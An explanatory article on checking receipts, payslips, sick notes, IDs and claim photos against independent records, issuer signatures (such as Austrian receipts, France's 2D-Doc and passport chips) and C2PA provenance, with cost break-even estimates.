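Among consumers, 36% named having a legitimate claim mistakenly flagged and denied as a top concern, while 21% named insurers paying out on forgeries. Honest claimants may soon have to provide more proof, because 45% of the claims professionals expect insurers to demand stricter proof of loss within three to five years.

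## Checking a claim against independent records

Stricter proof can come from checking with an outside source instead of examining the same document more closely. Corbeels argues that a picture of a receipt can no longer prove a purchase by itself. An employer can still use it to see which restaurant or card company to ask.

### A dinner on a company card

Suppose the employee who claimed the £84 dinner in Leeds paid with a company card.

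1. The restaurant charges the card, and the card company sends the employer a record of the payment.
2. The employee photographs the receipt and uploads it, and software reads the details from the picture.
3. The software looks for a payment that fits. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* recommends comparing the date, time, merchant name and total.
4. If it finds one, it merges the two into a single expense. Workday's *Automated Receipt and Credit Card Matching*, a guide to one such system, says this also reduces the risk of paying for the same purchase twice.
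5. The employee adds the reason for the dinner, and a manager approves it.
6. The employer pays the card bill, so the employee receives no money.

A receipt and its payment record won't always match exactly. A 10% tip added at the card terminal makes the payment £92.40 while the printed bill still shows £84.00, and the payment may be listed under the name of the restaurant's parent company. The software has to tolerate some differences. This does little harm on a company card, because the employer pays the amount on the card record. It would matter more if the employer repaid the total on the receipt.

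| False claim | What the card record shows | Does the match expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dinner that never took place | No payment | Yes |
| A £34 bill altered to £84 | £34.00 to the restaurant | Yes |
| An £84 family dinner claimed as a client dinner | £84.00 to the restaurant | No |
| £84 of wine from a supermarket, with a forged receipt for stationery | £84.00 to the supermarket | No |

A matching card record proves that someone used the card to pay a certain merchant a certain sum at a certain time, but not what they bought or whether it was for work. Accounting Today's *Tackling fraud in the age of AI-generated receipts* notes that often only the receipt can settle whether a purchase was legitimate, and recommends getting it directly from the merchant. Amazon Business, for example, can send the items, quantities and prices straight to the employer's system. A small café is unlikely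 to have such a link, though it could issue a digitally signed receipt. Even an accurate itemised receipt won't show who ate the meal, so the employer still needs to check the diary or ask the client.

### Cash and personal cards

Many employees have no company card, which is the biggest limit on card matching. *In search of a better source of truth for expense management*, by the travel and expense software company Perk, reports a survey in which 66% of respondents had no company card or worked where only certain staff could have one. An employer could ask employees without a card for their bank statements, but these can also be altered, and they reveal private spending. More staff may now welcome a company card. Emburse (2026) reports that the share of US employees who don't want to mix personal and business spending rose from 26% in 2024 to 50% in 2026.

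Cash purchases leave no card record, but they are easier to check once the receipts that match card payments have been set aside. Suppose 9,000 of an employer's 10,000 receipts match a card payment, and all 100 forgeries are among the other 1,000. The base rate of forgery in that group is 10%, so by the earlier break-even rule the employer could spend up to $9 checking each $100 claim. Detection software would also become more useful, because a much larger share of the receipts it flagged would be forged.

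There seem to be no published measurements of how much fraud employers find by matching claims to card records. An employer that introduces cards could measure this by counting how many of the old kinds of claim disappear.

### Payroll and bank data

Landlords and lenders have no card record of a salary, but an applicant can give them access to the payroll record. *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, a review by the US think tank CBPP, describes how "consent-based verification" works. The applicant follows a link, chooses an employer's payroll provider, a gig-work platform or sometimes a bank, and logs in with their own password. The service collects the data and sends the checker a single income report. The applicant never handles a payslip, so there is no native PDF to edit.

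The main alternative is a commercial database of records from employers and payroll companies, such as Equifax's The Work Number. According to CBPP, a report from it costs about $15, while one consent-based service costs about $3 per successful check. With $5,000 at stake, as in the earlier tenancy example, the database pays for itself if more than one payslip in 300 is false, and the cheaper service does if more than one in 1,500 is. These prices are for US benefits agencies, so a landlord may pay more. Garden-Monheit, Meuse and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Income Verification*, cite an estimate that US agencies spend nearly $1 billion a year on such data. They propose that employers report wages to the state every payday instead of every quarter, as payroll software in the UK already allows.

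Few people used the consent-based route in the one pilot with a published count. KFF Health News' *Officials Show Little Proof That New Tech Will Help Medicaid Enrollees* reports that Louisiana texted a link to just over 13,000 members of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and 894 of them (under 7%) completed the check. Those texted had a reason to respond, because the pilot was for members who had to verify their income (Louisiana Department of Health, *Louisiana Medicaid to launch consent-based verification pilot for income checks*, 2025). Some may have distrusted a text message asking them to log in, and others may have found it easier to send a payslip.

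People who do connect seem to finish quickly. Route Fifty's *States have more than one option for 2027 benefits verification* (2026) reports that most took under 15 minutes in recent pilots. An executive at Argyle, which sells the service, wrote the article, and the figure excludes people who gave up.

An optional record check does little against fraud when few applicants use it, unless those who decline face some other check, such as a call to the employer. If 7% of applicants shared their payroll data and every forger sent a payslip instead, the share of forgeries among the remaining payslips would rise only from 1% to about 1.08%.

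Some applicants can't use this route. *Reducing the burden of applying for public benefits*, from Nava, which builds government software, notes that people who are self-employed or earn cash often have no payslips. A bank login can fill the gap for some of them. People without a bank account can still share payroll data, and two of the services CBPP reviewed don't read bank accounts. Sharing payroll data instead of bank data also protects privacy, since a bank account shows far more than a salary.

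### A yes or no from the tax office

Canada has considered a way for lenders to confirm a borrower's income with the tax agency, with the borrower's consent, while revealing less. In Canada Revenue Agency's *Mortgage Industry Consultation on a Potential Income Verification Tool* (2025), 1,637 people in the industry answered a questionnaire. Asked whether a simple yes or no from the agency would be enough, 47% said no and 41% said yes.

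Those who wanted more said that some kinds of income don't count towards a mortgage, so a correct total could still mislead. They also feared that a typing error, a rounded figure or a forgotten bonus could produce a "no" without explanation, and an honest buyer could lose the house. Some suggested that the agency confirm whether the income falls within a range, which would solve the rounding problem while keeping the exact figure private.

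Checking looks well worth the cost even though fraud is rare. MPA's *Canadians call for tougher action on mortgage fraud* gives Equifax Canada's mortgage fraud rate as 0.19% at the end of 2024, with false financial documents in more than 90% of cases. At that rate, a $15 look-up that catches nine in ten forgeries pays for itself if each one it catches saves the lender about $8,800. The consultation puts the cost of a foreclosure at 20–30% of the property's value, or at least $80,000 on a $400,000 home, so the look-up would be worthwhile even if only one in nine of the borrowers it caught would have defaulted.

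MPA also reports that 72% of Canadians support letting lenders confirm income with the agency. The government had hoped to start in early 2025, but in March 2026 a member of parliament was still asking for a timetable, according to House of Commons of Canada's *Q-957* (2026).

### A code in the post

An organisation can confirm an address by posting a letter to it instead of asking for a utility bill. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, offers this to people whose address it can't confirm through phone records. According to *Login.gov identity verification with biometric flow* (2024), it posts a letter with a unique code to the address on the user's ID, and the user signs in and enters the code within 30 days. The letter takes five to ten business days (*Verify my address by mail*), so the method suits a benefits claim better than an urgent flat rental.

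The code shows that the user can collect post at the address, but not that they live there or that the name on the envelope is theirs. If the ID is forged, the forger may control the address on it, so the ID needs a separate check.

Login.gov doesn't seem to publish the share of letters that lead to a completed check, but its staff do test delivery. *GPO Designated Receiver*, from its staff handbook, explains that one team member is sent a letter every day and records when it arrives. The nearest figure covers the whole sign-up process. Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov's persistent technical issues* reports that officials at one agency saw 30–40% of users fail to create an account, but some may have had trouble with security settings rather than with proving their address.

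Honest people also fail these checks when their records are out of date. *Common Identity Verification Failures*, a Login.gov help page, says that records can take from a day to several months to reflect a new name, address or phone number. Someone who has just moved may fail the database check, and the letter may go to their old address if their ID still shows it. A person with no stable address may have nowhere to receive a letter. The page tells agencies to keep an alternative available, and some users can prove their identity at a post office.

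### Seeing the car and getting the goods back

An insurer can check a damage photo by inspecting the car. New York's insurance law, published by the State Senate, lets an insurer ask to inspect a car after a claim even if the owner has already repaired it. In that case, the owner and the repairer must also certify the repairs under penalty of perjury, so a false claim would require both to lie. The insurer may use the inspection results to value the car in a later claim.

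An inspection shows how bad the damage is, but it can't always show when it happened. An earlier record would help, and New York used to require many drivers to have their cars photographed when they bought insurance. According to the American Property Casualty Insurance Association's *New York Legislature Modernizes Insurance Laws*, the rule dated from the 1970s, when people insured cars that didn't exist and then reported them stolen.

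CARCO's *Stop Auto Fraud Now* claims that these inspections prevented $2.4 billion in false claims for old damage over five years. CARCO sells the inspections and was campaigning to keep the rule. The insurers' association, whose members would have saved most of that money, called the rule costly and said insurers had found cheaper ways to fight fraud.

The rule also hurt honest drivers, some of whom learned only after an accident that they had lost their cover because nobody had inspected the car, according to industry accounts in Insurance Journal (2023). InsuranceNewsNet's *NY to End Photo Inspections for New Car Insurance Policies* quotes an industry leader as saying that tens of thousands of customers a year needed cover reinstated. New York let insurers waive the inspection from May 2024, about a year before convincing image generators became widely available. Insurers that now receive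 edited photos may want those early records again, but they could collect them without cancelling the cover of drivers who are late for an inspection.

A shop can inspect the goods by asking for them back, but this is rarely worth the money on a $20 item. Chinese marketplaces have tried the cheaper option of letting sellers decide whether to refund a buyer without a return. Pinduoduo introduced refunds without returns in 2021 and its rivals followed, often at the seller's expense. After Alibaba let some merchants refuse these requests in August 2024, its marketplaces rejected an average of more than 400,000 a day over two months, Jiang and Cao reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. KrASIA's *China's e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds* adds that Alibaba's Taobao paid more than 300 million yuan ($42 million) to merchants who appealed. These figures don't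 show how many requests involved false photos, and some of the rejected customers may have been honest.

In April 2025 the largest platforms went further and agreed to leave these refunds to merchants, according to *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (Fan, 2025). Merchants bear the loss, so they have a reason to check claims closely. Lin, in *Delegating Returnless Refund Authority to Sellers*, studied a similar change on one large platform and found that sellers with this power refused opportunistic requests more often and improved their service, but also spent more on negotiating with buyers. Refunds without returns can still be the better policy for some goods. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should A Platform Adopt the Refund-Only Policy?*, argue that free returns can push good retailers to distort their prices to signal quality, and that dropping the return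 can leave everyone better off.

### Germany's electronic sick note

Germany has gone furthest in removing a document from an everyday check. Employees used to give their employer a paper sick note. *Änderungen ab 2025 beim eAU-Datenaustausch* (Lang, 2025), a talk by an official of the national association of health insurers, describes the electronic system that replaced it. Doctors have sent sick notes electronically to the patient's health insurer since October 2021, and employers have collected them from the insurer since 2023. Doctors had issued about 304 million electronic notes by December 2024.

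An employee who falls ill still tells the employer. The employer then sends a request to the insurer, which replies with a code, such as 2 for a valid sick note or 4 if it has no sick note on file. *elektr. Arbeitsunfähigkeitsbescheinigung* (2025), a paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, says that small firms without certified payroll software usually use a tool from the insurers' IT service. These firms therefore don't need to build their own data link.

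A forged paper note gains an employee nothing while this system works, but some employees still use paper, and employers should check those notes most carefully. Lang says that people with private health insurance still use paper notes, as do those with a foreign note. *FAQ eAU* (2025), from the large health insurer TK, explains that private doctors have no standard form and that no law allows employers to retrieve their notes. When an insurer returns code 4, the employee may also have to produce a replacement on paper.

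The system limits access to sick notes. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202512012* (2025), an instruction to staff of the federal employment agency, allows them to retrieve a jobseeker's note only after that person has reported sick. Employers no longer learn which practice issued a note, as agvChemie (2026), a chemical employers' association, complains. That protects patients but also removes a clue that one practice is issuing unusually many notes. The association also says that requesting each note creates a lot of extra work.

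The clearest measured effect of the electronic sick note is more complete records. WIdO's *Fehlzeiten-Bilanz 2025* (2026), by the research institute of the insurer AOK, found that insured employees missed an average of 23.3 days through illness in 2025 and 24.5 in the peak year of 2022. It attributes the high level since 2022 mainly to the electronic note, which captures more short illnesses. The higher figures could be mistaken for a rise in illness or dishonesty. There seems to be no published count of the forged notes that the change prevented.

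### Records that are false at the source

The German system can confirm that a doctor issued a note, but the doctor may have been misled. In *Forderungen der Arbeitgeber für eine zeitgemäße Weiterentwicklung der Lohnfortzahlung im Krankheitsfall* (2026), the BDA, the main employers' federation, calls for abolishing sick notes issued after a phone call because it considers them open to abuse.

If a utility company opens accounts in whatever name the customer gives, a fraudster can get a genuine bill for an invented person. The company will then confirm the account to anyone who asks, and a code posted to the address may reach the fraudster too. Login.gov accepts a changed detail only after several sources agree, and its sources include banks, government agencies and utilities. This helps only if some of those sources checked the person's identity themselves instead of copying what the customer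 told them.

Asking an employer to confirm a salary can fail if the employer is also invented. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, warned them in *Misrepresentation of Borrower Employment Scheme* (2018) about firms on loan applications that appeared not to exist. By January 2020 its list of suspect employers had reached 65, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae adds new entities to fake-employer list* (2020). Fannie Mae (2020) later described incomes that employers had confirmed but that looked too high for the job, with confirmations coming from private email accounts and personal phones.

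A lender can reduce the risk of accepting a false payslip by finding the employer's contact details independently and comparing the salary with public records of the firm's revenue. Tax records cost more to falsify, because a borrower who declared an extra $20,000 to support the payslip would owe tax on it.

False records also harm people who have done nothing wrong. *Got Your (Work) Number* (Hartly, 2025), a report for a US health-law organisation, describes a benefits recipient in California who faced a fraud charge because The Work Number listed her at a restaurant where she had never worked. A victim of identity theft lost food benefits in Virginia after the database showed her working in Alabama and Florida at the same time. When another person tried to correct an error in 2015, Equifax tested their identity with questions based on the same wrong data. Anyone who relies on such records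 needs to accept other evidence from people whose records are wrong, even if it is sometimes a letter or a payslip.

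## Documents and credentials signed by the issuer

Checking a claim against a record works only if someone keeps the record and answers questions about it. With a digital signature, the issuer attaches to the document a code that the recipient can test without calling anyone.

### How a signature works

Suppose a restaurant in Vienna issues receipt number 217 for €34.00. The restaurant has two linked numbers, a secret key that stays in its till and a public key that anyone may know. The steps below use small numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

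1. The till reduces the receipt's data to a short number, called a hash. In this example it adds the receipt number to the total in cents, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The sum is 217 + 3,400 = 3,617, which leaves 20.
2. The till applies the secret key, 7. It raises 20 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 26. That is the signature, and the till prints it with the data in a QR code.
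3. The employer's software reads the code and calculates the hash again from the data, which gives 20.
4. The software applies the public key, 3, to the signature. The cube of 26 is 17,576, which leaves 20 after division by 33. The two results match, so the signature is valid.

If an employee changes one digit to make the total €84.00, the hash becomes 4, but the signature still gives 20, so the test fails. The matching signature is 16, and calculating it requires the secret key.

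With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trial, and many altered receipts would have the right hash by chance. Austrian tills use a hash with about 10^77 possible values, so a chance match is practically impossible. Their signatures use a different kind of arithmetic, but the two keys have the same roles.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the matching secret key signed the data. A forger can make a pair of keys and sign an invented receipt, so the employer needs a certificate, which is a signed statement from a trusted body that a public key belongs to a particular business. The employer must also compare the signed data with the printed receipt, because the signature protects only the data in the code. If the code contains €34.00 and the printed total is €84.00, the receipt is false even though the signature is valid.

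### Signed receipts in Austria and Germany

Austria and Germany brought in signed receipts mainly to stop shops hiding sales from the tax office, so any protection for employers is a side effect. Austrian tills have needed a signing device since April 2017, according to the finance ministry's manual, *Handbuch Registrierkassen in FinanzOnline* (BMF, 2021). Shops there must issue receipts, and customers must accept them.

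Under Austria's *Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (BMF, 2015), the till signs its identifier, the receipt number, the date and time, the amount at each tax rate, the till's running total, the certificate's serial number and the previous receipt's signature. The till encrypts the running total so that customers can't read the shop's takings. Because each signature also covers the one before it, a shop that deletes a sale breaks the chain of signatures.

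The signature on an Austrian receipt doesn't cover item names, so it would expose a changed total but not a change from "wine" to "stationery", unless the two had different tax rates. Tills also sign practice transactions, which the receipt's code must label as training, so a valid signature doesn't always mean a sale took place.

Austria's free testing app scans a receipt's QR code and reports whether the receipt passes, but it is little use to an employer because the user must first enter an authorisation code that BMF gives only to the business that issued the receipt. The rules require that anyone can test the signature from the data on the receipt, so an employer could use other software. That software would need to allow for an Austrian rule that lets a shop keep using a certificate after its expiry date while the signature method still counts as secure. An ordinary signature checker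 might reject genuine receipts signed with an expired certificate.

In Germany, a draft regulation notified to the European Commission required tills to record each sale's start and end times, running number, contents and payment method. A security module sets the times and number and calculates a check value that would reveal later changes. An amendment drafted by the federal government added the check value to the printed receipt so that people could test it away from the shop, and let shops print a QR code in place of the readable text. *fiskalcheck App*, from fiskaly, which sells till-security services, describes a free app that scans these codes.

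A German employer can therefore test a receipt even if the employee paid in cash and there is no card record to match. If a clerk on $30 an hour takes ten seconds to scan a receipt, each test costs about 8 cents. Under the earlier break-even rule, with nine in ten forgeries caught, scanning $100 receipts pays for itself if more than about one in 1,100 is forged. For matching with card records, the threshold is about one in 45.

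No country seems to publish how often customers or employers test these signatures. Austria requires a business to test only the first receipt from a new till and one at the end of each year, so a café that issues 100 receipts a day for 300 days has to test about one in 30,000. Tax inspectors may test more. Slovenia's tax authority, FURS (2018), announced a prize draw with a top prize of €25,000 for people who collected receipts from different businesses or checked receipts from taxi drivers, hairdressers, dentists and others. It probably didn't expect many people to check receipts without a reward.

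### When a receipt has no signature

A forger who can't produce a valid signature can submit a receipt without one. This works if genuine receipts often lack signatures, as foreign receipts do. Genuine Austrian receipts can also lack one if the signing device fails and no other till is available. The shop then prints "Sicherheitseinrichtung ausgefallen" (security device failed) in place of the signature, and a forger can print the same words.

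The table uses the earlier employer, with 100 forgeries among 10,000 receipts, and assumes that every forgery arrives unsigned.

| Share of genuine receipts that are signed | Forged share of unsigned receipts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50% |

When few genuine receipts are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. Once more than about 55% of them are signed, there are enough forgeries among the unsigned receipts to justify checking every unsigned $100 receipt against a card record. An employer in Austria could reach that level quickly with local receipts, but a British employer whose staff occasionally visit Vienna could not.

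### Registering every invoice

Since 2014, Mexico has kept a central electronic record of all taxable transactions, each recorded as a digital invoice called a CFDI. A business that receives an invoice can look up its status in the database of SAT, the tax authority. An invented invoice has no entry, and one with a changed total won't match its entry.

*Validación de comprobantes fiscales*, a set of instructions from Mexico's national university (UNAM), requires people to look up their invoice on the tax authority's website, print the result and hand it in with the invoice. A claimant could forge the printout too, so it would be safer for university staff to do the look-up themselves.

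Slovenia registers receipts as shops issue them. According to FURS's *Postopek potrjevanja računa z uporabo elektronske naprave za izdajo računov*, the seller signs the receipt's data and sends it to the tax office, which checks the signature and returns a unique number.

Registration has changed invoice fraud in Mexico but not ended it. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) describes shell companies that issue registered invoices for business that never happened, so that their customers can claim larger tax deductions. Many of these companies have no employees or premises. The researchers analysed transactions from 2015 to 2018 and found more taxpayers whose trading patterns closely resembled those of the confirmed shell companies. The shell companies' invoices are genuine and match the tax authority's records, but the transactions they describe never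 took place.

Mexico has since added a requirement that each invoice cover a real transaction. *Fiscoactualidades* (2026), from Mexico's institute of accountants (IMCP), advises businesses to keep evidence of the transaction outside the invoice. An employer that received an invoice from such a company would need the same kind of evidence, such as a delivery note or a colleague who saw the work.

### France's barcode on bills and payslips

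France puts signatures on the documents people use to prove their address and income. Its system, 2D-Doc, is a square barcode that holds a document's main facts and date of issue. In *Sécurisation des données personnelles* (Assemblée nationale, 2023), the interior ministry tells a member of parliament that these facts include the customer's name and address on a utility bill, the net salary on a payslip and the taxable income on a tax notice.

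The issuer chooses the facts to protect, signs them with a company seal from an approved certification authority and prints them in a barcode, as CFONB's *Schéma de fonctionnement du CEV* (2020) sets out for French banks. The recipient scans the barcode with a free smartphone app and compares the signed facts with the text on the document. The barcode still works after printing or photocopying, so an applicant without a smartphone can hand over a paper bill.

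Scanning a payslip could cost a landlord much less than phoning the employer. If a scan takes a minute of somebody's time at $30 an hour, it costs 50 cents. With $5,000 at stake, it pays for itself if more than one payslip in 9,000 is false, while a $10 enquiry to the employer pays for itself only if more than about one in 450 is. A fraudster could still invent an employer, but would have to obtain a company seal in its name.

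French officials wanted the barcode because fraudsters had turned from forging identity documents to forging the papers that people submit to get genuine ones. People submit more than 20 million supporting documents a year in French administrative procedures, mostly bills and bank details, according to an Assemblée nationale text. Since 2013, offices that handle identity documents, vehicle registration and similar matters have been allowed to refuse a proof of address that has no technical guarantee of authenticity, according to a second Assemblée nationale text. They can't refuse one that carries the barcode, according to Service Public's *Application for an identity card or passport*.

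Outside those procedures, issuers choose whether to use the barcode. CFONB (2020) found no official text requiring it on other documents. A landlord may therefore receive a genuine payslip without one, and refusing it would penalise the tenant for the employer's decision. There seem to be no published figures for the share of French payslips and bills that carry the barcode, how often people scan it, or how many forgeries it has exposed.

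### Signed PDF statements

A bank can also sign the PDF file of a statement. The signature covers the file's contents, so editing the PDF normally invalidates it, and programs such as Adobe Acrobat show a warning when someone opens the edited file. Unlike the French barcode, this signature doesn't survive printing or photographing.

The weak point has been the software that displays the result of the signature check. The PDF format lets people add things to a signed file, such as a second signature or a comment, so the viewer has to decide which additions are harmless. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany showed that 21 of 22 desktop PDF viewers could present altered content as validly signed. The mathematics of the signatures was sound, but the viewers didn't properly check that the signature covered everything on the screen. The researchers reported the flaws to the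 software makers.

The same university's later work on "shadow attacks" found 16 of 29 PDF viewers vulnerable. In these attacks, someone hides content in a document before another person signs it, then reveals that content after the signing. The attacks threaten contracts more than bank statements, because a bank prepares the statements it signs. A lender that relies on signed PDFs should keep its viewer up to date or check the files with a separate validation tool.

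Few people notice a missing signature. A forger can submit a forged bank statement as an unsigned PDF, and a landlord who doesn't know whether that bank signs its statements has no reason to object.

### The chip in a passport

Passports have the best-established signatures of any everyday document. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the standard, says more than a billion passports have chips.

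A passport's chip stores the printed details and the holder's portrait as separate files. The issuing state calculates a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. A chip reader recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, checks the signature, and uses a certificate to trace it to the country's main signing key. If someone swaps the portrait, its hash no longer matches. The reader needs details printed inside the passport to access the chip, which stops a stranger from reading it through a closed bag.

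Checking the issuer's signature doesn't detect a perfect copy, because the copied files carry the same valid signature. Many passport chips therefore hold a secret key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the reader checks that signature with a public key stored among the signed files. A copied chip can't sign the number because it lacks the secret key, and replaying an earlier reply fails because the reader sends a new number each time. But some countries leave this feature out, and some apps that read passports may not use it.

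In a remote identity check that doesn't read the document's chip, a forger can put their own face beside a real person's details. If the software takes the portrait from the chip, the forger's selfie has to match the real holder's face. The issuer's signature can't reveal a wrong portrait if the passport office accepted it.

Organisations lose most of this benefit if they accept a photo of the passport whenever the chip can't be read. Some honest customers need that option because their phones can't read chips, but forgers will choose it too. A bank could ask customers who use it for a further check, such as a visit to a branch.

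### Licences and wallets on a phone

A passport chip discloses all of the holder's printed identity details, which is more than a shop selling alcohol needs. A mobile driving licence that follows the international standard can disclose one fact at a time.

The licensing office pairs each fact, such as the name, the address and "over 18: yes", with a different random number. It hashes each pair, signs the list of hashes and sends everything to the holder's phone. In the shop, the phone sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and its random number to the shop's reader. The reader hashes the fact and number together, checks that the result is in the list and verifies the signature. The phone also signs a fresh message with its own key, so a copy of the data on another phone would fail.

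The random numbers hide the facts the holder doesn't share. Without them, a shop could find the customer's date of birth by hashing each of the roughly 36,525 dates in the last hundred years and looking for a match in the list.

The EU plans to put such credentials in a Digital Identity Wallet, an app for identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. Each member state must offer at least one by 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules came into force. RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* explains this deadline for Estonia.

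Most EU member states will miss the deadline for launching digital identity wallets. In early 2026 no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to an EU cybersecurity agency document quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that three of the 27 states had delivered one by mid-September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that on 2 December a senior Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and expected the wallet in the first half of 2027.

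The last two accounts may use different definitions. States are supposed to provide a certified wallet, but the Latvian official said the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. The three early apps may therefore not count yet. The cybersecurity agency opened consultation on its draft certification scheme only in April 2026, according to Interoperable Europe. Yet the Council of the EU published a review of 42 digital policy recommendations in which only the one on the wallet was rated as making significant progress.

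Banks, landlords and employers therefore can't rely on the wallet yet. Even after it launches, a forger can say they don't use it, and that excuse will be plausible until most honest people do.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A signature on a bill proves what the utility wrote, but not who is holding the bill. France's barcode works on a photocopy, so a thief with a photocopy of someone's electricity bill has valid proof of that person's address. The bill has to be checked together with something that ties the name to a face, such as a passport chip.

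Receipts have a similar weakness. Austria's signed data doesn't include the customer's name, so an employee could submit a genuine receipt that a stranger left behind. The table compares a signed receipt with a company card record for several kinds of false claim.

| False claim | Does testing the signature expose it? | Does the card record expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dinner that never took place | Yes | Yes |
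| A €34 bill altered to €84 | Yes | Yes |
| Wine from a supermarket, with a forged receipt for stationery | Yes | No |
| A stranger's genuine receipt | No | Yes |
| A family dinner claimed as a client dinner | No | No |
| A genuine receipt claimed twice | Only if the employer compares receipt numbers | Only if each payment can support one claim |

Together, the two checks catch every claim here except the family dinner. The "Yes" entries for signatures depend on the employer also following up unsigned receipts.

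Signed receipts make double claims easier to find. Two photos of the same paper receipt can look different, but the till identifier and receipt number in the signed code are the same, so software can match them exactly. An employee with two jobs could still claim the same receipt from both. Neither employer would notice unless they shared data or a central register recorded claims as well as sales.

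Signatures also can't correct a false entry by the issuer. In October 2021, valid EU Covid certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online. Officials found no sign that a secret key had leaked and suspected that someone had misused access to a genuine issuing system.

### Stolen and weak keys

Anyone who obtains an issuer's secret key can sign forgeries that pass the signature check. Austrian shops must report the theft or loss of a signing device without undue delay, and the finance ministry (BMF) records the report in a database. This record protects an employer only if the employer's software receives notice that the key is no longer trustworthy.

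The damage from a stolen signing key depends on how much that key signs. A thief could use one to forge anything from a single café's receipts to identities backed by a state's passport key. States limit this risk by keeping the main key offline and using it only to approve working keys, which they replace every few months. They can then withdraw trust from one working key without affecting every passport in circulation.

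A key can also be too weak. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards that would let an attacker with enough computing power work out the secret key from the public one. Estonia suspended the certificates that November and reported no known misuse. Holders had to update their cards to replace the keys, which they could do online.

Quantum computers could eventually break the signature methods that most passports and tills use today. The Record reported that in early December 2026, US officials urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography after unpublished discoveries about methods now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

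### People without a signed document, and tracking

Requiring signed documents could shut out people whose landlord, employer or electricity supplier doesn't issue them. The French rules carry this risk because an office may refuse an unsigned bill. But under the same government guidance, someone who lives with a relative can use the relative's proof of address with a signed declaration, and a homeless person can register an address with an approved organisation. RIA says that the EU wallet will be voluntary and generally free, and that Estonians can keep using their ID cards.

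A central register raises privacy objections because it gives the tax authority a record of every sale, even if nobody ever questions the receipt. A checker can test a signed document without telling the issuer, so a licensing office needn't learn which bars its drivers visit. But two shops that see the same signature can tell that they served the same person. Issuers can reduce this problem by giving each phone a batch of credentials with different signatures, each to be used once. A shop and the issuer could still identify the customer by working together, since the issuer knows which signatures it gave to whom. Newer methods called zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting the phone prove that it has a valid signature without showing it.

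Signed credentials can also protect people better than the copies they replace. The French parliamentary question was about people looking for flats, who hand over documents that criminals could use to borrow money in their names. In its reply, published in January 2024, the ministry described an app, then in testing, that would produce a single-use proof of identity to replace a photocopied card. If a landlord leaked that proof, a thief could do much less with it than with a copy of the card.

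## Photographs with a signed record of origin

A utility can sign a bill because it wrote the bill and knows what it should contain. A photo of a cracked bumper or a broken vase has no issuer and comes from a claimant who wants money, so a signature on it is useful only if it comes from the camera or app that took the photo. Even then, it proves less than a signature on a bill, because it can show that a particular kind of device recorded the image but not what caused the damage.

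The main standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The group calls its provenance records Content Credentials.

### From the shutter to the check

Suppose a driver photographs a cracked bumper with a phone that supports the standard. C2PA describes a process like this:

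1. The camera app takes the picture and notes facts about it, such as the time and the device.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, as an Austrian till does with a receipt.
3. It puts the hash and the facts into a record, signs the record with a secret key and usually stores it inside the image file.
4. If the driver brightens the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a new record of the change and signs it with its own key.
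5. The insurer's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from a trusted body.

C2PA (2025) keeps one list of bodies that may issue certificates to signers and another of services that supply trusted timestamps. Each signer's certificate also gives an assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. Older products used an interim list, which C2PA planned to freeze on 1 January 2026. Checking software doesn't have to accept that list, so two programs can give different results for the same older photo.

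The record can have gaps. If the driver crops the photo in a program that ignores the standard and then opens it in one that supports it, the second program signs the cropped version without recording the crop. An insurer that wants to see the whole car should therefore ask for the camera's original file.

### Marking genuine photos and marking AI images

Cameras can sign genuine photos, and AI companies can label the images their models make. The two kinds of mark support different conclusions.

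| Mark | If it is present | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's signature | A trusted device recorded the image | An older phone, a copied file or a forgery |
| AI label or watermark | A model made or edited the image | A genuine photo, a lost label or a generator that adds none |

AI companies can label images with the same kind of signed metadata that cameras use. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* reports that images from OpenAI's GPT-4o carried this metadata, but checkers needed a special tool to read it and users might be able to remove it. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, finds that watermarks survive more changes to a file than metadata does, and recommends them for information that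 isn't critical to security, such as an AI label or a pointer to the full record.

Watermarks could help most with the fake images that people are worst at spotting. In the Montreal experiment, one of Google's generators fooled the most participants, and Google adds its SynthID watermark to its models' images. A test for that watermark should expose many of those pictures, however realistic they look, if the watermark is undamaged.

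A photo without an AI label is hardly more trustworthy than one that hasn't been checked for a label. If an insurer receives 10,000 claim photos, 100 of them forged, and 20 of the forgeries still have a readable label, it can stop those 20. The other 9,980 photos include 80 forgeries, so the forged share falls only from 1% to 0.8%. Forgers who know about the label will remove it or use a generator that doesn't add one, so the remaining 80 forgeries will probably include those by the most determined forgers.

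Signed metadata also gets lost by accident. Magnet Forensics' *C2PA and media authentication*, from a company that sells forensic software, explains that each application that sends, edits or processes a photo creates a new file, and must support the standard to carry the record over. If a photo passes through three applications and each has an 80% chance of keeping the record, the record survives about half the time. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online, where software can find it using a watermark or the picture's own features.

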